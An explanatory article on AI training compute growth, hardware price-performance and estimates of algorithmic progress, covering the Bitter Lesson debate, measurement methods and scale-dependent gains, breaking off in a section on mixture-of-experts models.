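# Compute growth and algorithmic progress in AI, and how long compute-intensive techniques stay valuable

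## The question and the quantities behind it

Some techniques in artificial intelligence (AI) are useful only to those who can run a great deal of computation. Neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks, was initially one of them. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once, and the search took weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). Two years later, *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) achieved a similar result with one GPU in less than a day.

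Cheaper chips explain little of that. The older search trained each candidate network from scratch, measured its accuracy and discarded the trained weights. Pham and colleagues let all candidates share one set of weights, and needed less than a thousandth of the GPU-hours. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, falling hardware prices alone would take about 17 years to produce a saving that large.

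It is harder to say whether the technique lost or gained value. There was little reason to run the original procedure once a similar result took so little compute, but anyone with a GPU could now run some form of automated search. Whether a technique stays worth using and whether only a few can afford it are separate questions, and they can have different answers because they depend on different quantities.

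### Compute, loss and algorithmic progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed, and describes a chip rather than a training run.)

OpenAI, in an early analysis of large training runs, counted FLOP in two ways. One starts from the network. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image. Each step is two operations, and training triples the work, because after every forward pass the error has to travel back through the network. AlexNet saw 1.2 million images 90 times each, which gives

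0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware. Two GPUs, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s, ran for about five and a half days. If they achieved a third of that speed, the total comes to 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two methods often agree about this closely, though OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for quantities that change this fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 model took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times AlexNet's total.

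Training compute excludes the operations a finished model uses to produce answers. This omission matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large recent gains from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and adds that more compute in initial training still helps.

Loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers, so lower is better. A language model's loss is high when the model gives little probability to the word that actually comes next. A scaling curve plots loss against training compute. For many methods the curve is close to a power law over a wide range, L ≈ a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that depend on the method. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent, and cutting it by another 11 percent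 would take another tenfold increase. Small improvements to models already trained with a lot of compute are therefore expensive, and a method that reaches the same loss with less compute is worth a lot of money.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. On the graph, a better method has a scaling curve that lies below and to the left of the old one. The horizontal distance between the curves shows the compute saved at equal performance, and the vertical distance shows the performance gained at equal compute. The horizontal distance gives the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method, called the reference algorithm, needs to match the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both distances, using a capability score in place of loss. Many estimates of algorithmic progress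 also include gains from better data, which is not strictly an algorithm but is hard to separate out.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. It is the amount of compute the reference algorithm would have needed to get the same result.

### Three sources of growth

Effective compute can grow because each operation gets cheaper, because developers spend more, or because algorithms improve. Hardware price-performance is the name for the first of these, the number of operations a dollar buys. The three multiply:

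effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a developer spends $1 million on a training run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. A year later, the developer spends $3 million, a dollar buys 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a new algorithm matches the old one's performance with half the compute. Training compute is now 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The better algorithm doubles that to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, nine times the starting point (3 × 1.5 × 2). After a second year of the same growth, effective compute would be 81 times the starting point.

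A university group that spends the same $1 million every year still sees its effective compute grow by a factor of 1.5 × 2 = 3 a year. After two years it can afford work that requires 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, which the developer could do after one. But the gap between them widens by a factor of three every year, so work at the developer's current limit moves further out of the group's reach.

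The actual rates for budgets and hardware are fairly close to these made-up ones. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated 5 November 2026, and the more detailed pages behind it.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | dashboard of November 2026 |
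| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× (90% interval 1.36× to 1.66×) | 2023 to 2025 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |

A growth rate for "frontier" models needs a definition of "frontier", and here Epoch AI illustrates the trend with the top five models. Multiplying the growth in spending (3.5×) by the growth in operations per dollar (1.49×) gives about 5.2×, close to the measured growth in training compute, even though the periods differ. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for about three quarters of that growth and cheaper operations for the rest. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, also mostly from higher spending. An older Epoch AI estimate has spending on large-scale models rising by only 2.4× a year, so either spending growth has sped up or the choice of models affects the estimate a good deal.

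The hardware rate is an average of uneven growth. According to Epoch AI, price-performance rose by about 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. Over nine years, that is again 49 percent a year, so the recent figure does not look like an anomaly. That figure is based on purchase prices and on peak speeds from specification sheets, adjusted for numerical precision. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look more cost-effective than they would be at the price an outside customer would pay.

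Growth in training compute can also be divided into physical factors. Epoch AI estimates that each year since 2018, chips have become 1.41 times as fast, developers have used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs have lasted 1.53 times as long. Epoch AI argues on economic grounds that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

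The supply of chips limits how long AI developers' computing budgets can keep growing at their current pace. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is growing by 4× a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the supply of new chips is growing by 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. A company can grow faster than the supply as long as its share is small. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, and that share can double once, perhaps twice. After that, Epoch AI argues, growth at the top developers would depend on how fast the industry builds chips and data centres, which already cost close to $1 trillion a year.

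### Why a cheaper technique is not an obsolete one

If computation per dollar grows 49 percent a year, the price of a fixed amount of computation falls tenfold in a little under six years. A run that costs $10 million today would cost about $1 million then, and about $100,000 after another six years. Falling prices therefore gradually end a technique's exclusivity, even without algorithmic progress.

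Falling hardware prices do not make a compute-intensive technique obsolete, because they make its rivals cheaper too. If the technique needs 10²⁴ FLOP and a rival needs 10²³ FLOP for the same result, the rival costs a tenth as much both before and after a price cut. If no rival can reach the result, cheaper hardware only means that more people use the expensive technique. To displace it, someone has to improve the algorithms so that the same result takes fewer operations. The exception is that chips do not speed up all methods equally, so a new generation that suits the rival's kind of arithmetic can change the ratio of their costs.

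A technique can stay in use after it becomes easier, as large-scale training on text has. OpenAI's training run for the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took two weeks. Epoch AI calculates that the same run would take under two hours on xAI's Colossus supercomputer. Developers have used the extra capacity for bigger runs.

So "how long does the advantage last?" is ambiguous. The shelf life of a technique can mean:

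- how long only a few can afford it,
- how long no cheaper method matches it,
- how long leading developers go on using it.

Computer chess shows how these can differ. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes two programs, Leela and Stockfish. Leela learned the game from only the rules, by playing at enormous scale. Stockfish was a conventional program that searched through possible moves. Its developers adopted Leela's deep-learning approach, but trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, put it inside their efficient search, and won. Stockfish runs on a phone, so nearly everybody can now use a neural network that judges chess positions, and the strongest programs still use them. But the very large network lost to a method that needed less compute. How long a technique lasts therefore depends largely on how broadly one defines it. Learned evaluation and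 architecture search have both lasted, but the huge evaluation network and Zoph and Le's particular way of searching for architectures lost their lead.

### Two expectations

One could reasonably expect cheaper methods to replace expensive ones quickly. A method that costs millions gives others a strong reason to look for a cheaper one, first versions are usually wasteful, and a result is easier to reach once people know it is possible. Architecture search and chess both fit this pattern.

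One could also expect the reverse. If everyone's compute keeps growing, methods that make good use of large amounts of it should gain a larger advantage each year over methods designed for small budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some quantitative support. It suggests, partly by extrapolation, that most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations whose advantage depends on scale.

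The best-known statement of this second view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that researchers tend to work as if the compute available to them were fixed, so they try to improve a system by building in what humans know about the problem. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity can make it harder for the system to use more compute. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, compute becomes much cheaper, and general methods that can use it outperform those built on human knowledge. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. His four examples are chess, where deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997; Go, where search combined with learning succeeded twenty years later; speech recognition, where statistical models beat hand-coded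 knowledge of words and the vocal tract; and computer vision.

The cases are real, but Sutton picked them with hindsight, and they support a narrower claim than that compute-intensive techniques gain value. In each case, a general method that uses a lot of compute beats methods built on human knowledge. None of the cases compares it with a general method that uses less compute. That comparison arose in architecture search, where both methods used learning to do the searching, and *The Bitter Lesson* gives no reason to expect the more compute-intensive one to win.

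Sutton attributes the growth in compute to Moore's law, the long exponential fall in the cost of computation. That explanation fits the period up to about 2012, when the compute used in notable training runs was doubling roughly every two years, by OpenAI's count. It fits the years since much less well, because most of the growth has come from higher spending. Unlike cheaper computation, which gives everyone more compute, higher spending adds compute only for those with the larger budgets.

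The roboticist Rodney Brooks published the main objection, *A Better Lesson*, within about a week. Brooks argues that the successful systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in a different part of the system. Convolutional networks, the standard tool for labelling images, work because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this from scratch would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and the training regime, and they build and label the data. Brooks therefore judges a solution by the total resources it uses, including human effort and energy. Brooks added that Moore's law was slowing and that only very large companies could afford training runs on the scale that Sutton's approach requires.

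Seven years later, some parts of Brooks's argument have aged better than others. The slowdown did not reach AI chips, whose performance per dollar has kept doubling in under two years. His prediction about large companies has held up well, although he also called the arrangement unsustainable, and so far budgets have kept growing. His central point, that human ingenuity moves elsewhere, seems largely right. Sharing weights among candidate networks is a good example, because this human idea had more effect than a thousandfold increase in hardware would have. But the point damages Sutton's argument less than Brooks suggests, because designing a method that uses compute well is different from writing knowledge of chess or phonetics into it.

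Language models make the dispute harder to settle. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* points out that a game program can generate unlimited training data by playing, while a language model needs text that people wrote, so scaling up has increased the dependence on human knowledge. Sutton agrees at least in part. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that large language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in "lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. If that happens, today's most compute-intensive technique would itself become an example of the bitter lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

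## How fast algorithms improve, and how this is measured

Hardware price-performance grows by a fairly well-established 49 percent a year, but the rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. For language models, estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Combined with cheaper chips, the lower rate would cut the cost of a given result a hundredfold in about three years, and the higher rate in about one.

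Estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain because nobody observes it directly. Developers seldom rerun an old method with modern amounts of compute, so researchers usually have to guess how much compute it would have needed to match a newer one. They usually credit algorithms with whatever improvement training compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, by crediting technology with whatever growth labour and capital do not explain. Any mistake about how much compute a model used, or about how much compute helps, therefore affects the estimate of algorithmic progress.

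### Holding performance fixed

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and find, year by year, the training run that reaches it with the least computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers. They used AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where the right label was among the model's five best guesses 79.1 percent of the time. They trained about a dozen later designs, mostly from public code and with little tuning, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet.

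By 2019, a design called EfficientNet-b0 could match AlexNet's 2012 performance with 44 times less training compute. The compute required had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7× a year. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, gives a factor of 11 over the same period. On those figures, the two gains together made it nearly 500 times cheaper to train a classifier as good as AlexNet.

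The 44-fold gain came partly from fewer passes through the training images, called epochs, and partly from fewer operations per epoch. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0 matched it in about four, 22 times fewer, and each epoch took half as many operations. The mix was different for earlier record holders. GoogLeNet matched AlexNet in 11 times fewer epochs, but each epoch took 2.6 times as many operations, for a net gain of 4.3 times. ShuffleNet v2 needed 4.5 times fewer epochs and 5.5 times fewer operations per epoch, for a total gain of 25 times. The overall trend looks fairly smooth, but neither the number of epochs nor the operations per epoch fell steadily.

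The result also depends on how efficiently the original model was trained. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent after 62 epochs, and the last 28 added only 0.3 points. If training had stopped at 62 epochs, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. Over seven years, that lowers the annual rate only from about 1.7× to 1.6×.

The learning rate schedule for the newer models mattered more. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights, and standard recipes cut it tenfold every 30 epochs. Many of the newer designs reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every model except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy. But they did little else to make the newer designs learn quickly, and they expect more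 tuning would have increased the gain.

Counting operations isolates the algorithm's contribution. Hernandez and Brown also found that the operations needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier from 2015, had fallen tenfold. The cost of reaching that accuracy in a public competition fell even more, 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, because entrants also gained from better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware.

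The method's main weakness is that its results depend on the task and threshold chosen: Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that the estimated pace can vary by about a factor of ten with the benchmark and score. Algorithms appear to contribute little if the score is easy, because early models can reach it with a little extra compute, and to explain nearly everything if the score is so hard that early models might need an almost unlimited amount. Hernandez and Brown found similar rates when they checked two accuracy thresholds, with the compute needed halving every 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months for ResNet-50's. But in machine translation they found a 61-fold gain in three years, a halving time of six months, and their few estimates for the games Go and Dota showed even faster progress.

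The method also measures progress only after a system has first reached the chosen level of performance. AlexNet outperformed all earlier systems, and nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such first achievements may represent efficiency gains of a hundredfold or more, so they think their 44-fold estimate is more likely too low than too high.

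In 2013, Katja Grace had already compared progress in algorithms with progress in hardware for chess, Go, physics simulation, mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers) and SAT solving (determining whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula). She found that, over several decades, algorithms had contributed from half as much as hardware to about as much. For the two games, she estimated how much a doubling of hardware improved play and credited software with the rest, so her software estimates for them were also residuals. Grace advised treating the figures as optimistic, partly because problems with good measures of progress probably improve faster than others.

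The cleanest data in these older fields come from commercial solvers for mixed-integer problems. On fixed hardware, they doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a total gain of several hundred thousand times, while Moore's law gave a gain of about 1,500 times. The head of a solver company designed the benchmark, so the solver figure is probably somewhat high. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a direct experiment on SAT solvers. Researchers ran 2019 solvers on 1999 computers and early-2000s solvers on 2019 computers, and both combinations solved about the same number of problems.

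### Fitting a curve to many models

For language models, Ho and colleagues replaced retraining with statistics. They gathered over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. For each model they also needed the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network), the amount of training text and the date. They started from a known scaling law:

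L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that no model can get below, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each word of text become more useful over time by replacing N with N × e^(α′t) and D with D × e^(β′t), where t is the number of years since a reference date. They estimated α′ and β′ from the data.

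Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If better methods doubled the value of a parameter every 24 months and the value of a word of training data every 12 months, effective compute would double every eight months (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8).

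Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× reduction each year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.4×. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

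They also used the model to estimate the effect of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It lowered the reducible part of the loss by only 4.6 percent. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, this improvement equaled a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress.

If the estimated rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion times. Physical compute accounts for slightly under two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale. A separate calculation, which averages each factor's contribution to the predicted improvement, puts compute's share at 60 to 95 percent.

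The figure of 22,000 is much less certain than the annual rate behind it, because compounding over nine years magnifies any error. A halving time of 14.3 months would give a total gain of about 190-fold, and one of 4.5 months would give about 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues note that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also caution that some innovations help only large models and others only small ones, in which case no single number describes the gain.

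These results end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which includes learning from human feedback and training models to reason at length before answering, has since become a large part of the work. The figures are still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a rate of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches this interval. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, keeps the central value of about 3× but uses updated data to widen the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

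### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer estimates are higher. Aaron Scher measured how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls, using models released between 2023 and 2025 and their scores on an index that combines several benchmarks. For each of a range of scores, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average falls about 60-fold. Scher's overall judgement is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200, according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI.

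*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability score per model, and then fits a line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability improves with compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The paper estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama, each with four models that differ in size but share a training recipe. The average slope is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

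Small differences in the slope k change the estimated annual gain a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models give a slope of 0.20 and an annual gain of 4×. The Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×, and the paper finds no explanation for the difference. A regression on all the models at once also gives 20× (7× to 40×), but it is hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time in that regression. Drawing lines through the most efficient models, as Scher did, gives gains from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

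Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by the length of tasks an AI system can finish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long software tasks take skilled people, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3× a year. Within families of models built the same way, the horizon grew only in proportion to compute raised to a power of about 0.45. Effective compute must therefore have grown about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew 4-fold a year, algorithms supplied the remaining factor of 3.5, the paper's central estimate, with an interval of 2 to 37.

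In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho weighs these studies and estimates algorithmic progress at about 10× a year for all stages of training together, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. Ho admits that this number might change from one day to the next. The claim that the compute requirement falls severalfold each year is firmer, because different methods support it.

Two papers from 2026 point to lower rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and arrives at about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. The main estimate is that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, falls by about 3.2× a year. This is inferred from the prices of models with public weights, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It measures the efficiency of running models, so it is not directly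 comparable to the training estimates, three of which are also in the pool.

The findings in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) are harder to reconcile with rapid progress. The researchers used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate, for six benchmarks, roughly the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted this boundary to earlier models and checked it against later ones. It still held on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of later models below it was within 2 percent of the expected share. On mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept advancing.

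If compute requirements had been falling tenfold a year on all tasks, later models should have exceeded the old boundaries on nearly all of them. Scores that level off near a benchmark's maximum could hide some of the progress. Recent gains have also probably been large in mathematics and other skills that developers have trained for, and much smaller elsewhere.

| Source | Period | Stage | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
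|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | All training (image classifiers) | Fixed performance | 1.7× | None given |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Fitted scaling law | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× (95%) |
| Scher, with the judgement Epoch AI reports | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Lines through efficient models | 16× to 60×; judgement 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Capability score against compute | 6× | 1× to 50× across Llama families |
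| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Time horizon against compute | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | As of February 2026 | All training | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, October 2026 | Mainly running models | Weighted pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithmic progress. It argues that regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold based on training compute, and that such thresholds could become unworkable if training a dangerous model eventually required only a small cluster of chips.

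### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher's lines start with the first model to reach a score, which may have used more compute than necessary, and continue through later models that reached it with less. They therefore measure how fast others catch up, which is the rate that matters for whether only a few can afford a given capability. This rate can be much higher than the rate at which better algorithms improve the best models, because followers know that the result is possible and can learn from the leader's methods or from its model's output.

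Distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example cited in Ho's essay for Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of the performance of a larger model called BERT with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. The saving is relevant to how much compute a follower needs to match an existing result, but it is little guide to what a developer could do without a larger model to learn from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models known to be distilled, but developers often do not disclose how they trained a model. Including the known distilled models lowers its estimate only from 6× to about 5×.

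The data are also sparse. An estimate needs a model's training compute, its release date and a score that can be compared with those of much older models, but leading developers often keep the compute secret. With only a handful of models per trend line, one unusual model can produce an implausible slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 5¹²-fold reduction, or about 240 million-fold. One of Scher's trend lines falls 30,000-fold a year. Using medians reduces the effect of such outliers but cannot make up for the missing models.

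The estimates mostly leave out post-training, because little is public about how much compute it uses. Epoch AI roughly estimates that individual techniques were typically worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute, and that early reasoning training was worth about a 10-fold increase on tests of science and mathematics. Anthropic has given an informal rate of 3× a year without explaining it. If pre-training and post-training each contributed 3× a year, the total would be 9×, close to Ho's 10×, but Ho presents that number as a guess and does not derive it this way.

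Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this by scoring models separately on benchmarks whose results leading developers publish and on other benchmarks. Models scored higher on the published ones by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test used only 19 recent benchmarks, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the result makes it unlikely that tuning accounts for most of a 6-fold annual gain.

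Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic problem. The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at a given time. But some have better algorithms than others, and developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. The estimates therefore mix the effect of scale with the effect of algorithm quality.

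The error could go in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a developer with better algorithms might already be ahead of competitors with a modest amount of data and see no reason to use more. The fit would then underestimate the value of data and overestimate algorithmic progress, which it measures as the improvement attributed to the passage of time.

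Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that Ho and colleagues overestimate the rate of progress. The exponent β, which links data to loss, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments that keep the algorithm the same, but about 0.04 in their fit. The estimated exponential growth rate has β in its denominator, so a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by this factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, making algorithmic progress slower than the improvement in chips.

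Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. A simulation shows that a less extreme bias can still matter. With true progress set at 45 percent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and the hidden quality of algorithms produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93 percent. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating.

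The later estimates from capability scores and time horizons are less exposed to it. They measure the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe, so differences between developers do not distort the slope. But they depend on a few families from Meta and Alibaba, and one unusual family, such as Llama 3.1, can change the result severalfold. Both kinds of estimate also assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* rejects this assumption because progress so far has favoured large training runs.

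### One comparison worked through

These difficulties affect even a simple estimate based on two models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and released gpt-oss-20b, a small model with public weights, in August 2025. Ho points out in an essay for Epoch AI that the two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

To convert this difference in score into a compute-equivalent gain, Ho uses the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other models, excluding those trained to reason. Ho then converts the gain to a yearly rate using the time between the two releases. The result is 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to about 30× to 3,000× over five years.

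Because the two models used roughly equal compute, the improvement in score can be measured without guessing how an old method would perform at a scale it never reached, but converting that improvement to compute requires such a guess. OpenAI's later models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the relationship between compute and score across them probably makes compute look more effective than it was for GPT-3's recipe, which would make the estimated gain too small. Other errors make it too large. Developers had five more years to prepare models for exams like MMLU, and gpt-oss-20b can reason at length before it answers, using computation that does not count towards training. If OpenAI also used a larger model to generate some of gpt-oss-20b's training data, the total omits the larger model's compute.

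## Techniques whose advantage grows or shrinks with compute

Some techniques save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Others save more as training runs grow, and a few help small models but make large ones perform worse, so a single compute-equivalent gain cannot describe either of these groups.

### The gain as a function of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the gain from a new method as a function of training compute, f(C). If training a model with the old method takes C operations, the new method can match that model with C/f(C) operations. A gain below 1 means that the new method needs more compute than the old one.

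The function has a simple form when both scaling curves are power laws. Take the reducible loss, the part above the floor that no model can get below. Suppose it falls as a × C^(−α) with the old method and as b × C^(−β) with the new one. The two perform equally well when

a × C^(−α) = b × (C / f(C))^(−β),

and solving for f(C) gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant, so the technique is scale-invariant. If β is larger than α, the new method's loss falls faster and its gain grows with compute. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks. The curves cross where f(C) = 1, which happens at

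crossover compute = (b/a)^(1/(β − α)).

For example, let α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, and let the curves cross at 10²⁰ FLOP. Then f(C) = (C/10²⁰)^0.2.

| Compute with the old method | Gain f(C) | Compute the new method needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.4 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 | 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.5 | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 | 10²⁴ FLOP |

The new method needs more compute than the old one in a small run but 90 percent less in a very large one. If the compute used in leading training runs grows fourfold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4^0.2, or about 32 percent, each year without any new idea. This would appear as steady algorithmic progress in an estimate that attributes any improvement over time to algorithms.

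The example also shows how a technique can gain value as compute gets cheaper. At recent growth rates, a university group with a fixed budget needs almost six years to go from 10¹⁹ FLOP to the crossover at 10²⁰, where the technique becomes worth using, while a leading developer needs under a year and a half. Cheaper hardware brings both to the crossover, but the developer gets there first and then benefits more from the technique.

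### Fast algorithms that lose on small inputs

Computer scientists have long known that some algorithms are faster than others only above a certain input size, called the crossover point. The schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm takes about n^2.81, but it needs extra additions and moves more data, so it is faster only on large matrices.

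Measured algorithmic progress depends on the size of the problem. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied 113 families of algorithms and found that about half had improved little or not at all. The share that had improved at least as fast as hardware was 30 percent for inputs of a million items and 43 percent for inputs of a billion.

Some algorithms become faster than their rivals only on inputs too large for anyone ever to use. Computer scientists call them "galactic". David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published one in 2019 for multiplying whole numbers. Its running time grows more slowly than that of any earlier method, but their proof covers only numbers with more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

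The comparison with AI is imperfect because mathematicians can derive a matrix algorithm's exponent by counting its steps, while researchers have to estimate α and β for neural networks by fitting curves to a limited range of training runs. The exponents may be different outside that range.

### Mixture-of-experts models and a forecast about them

An ordinary "dense" language model uses all its parameters on every token, which is a word or part of a word. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

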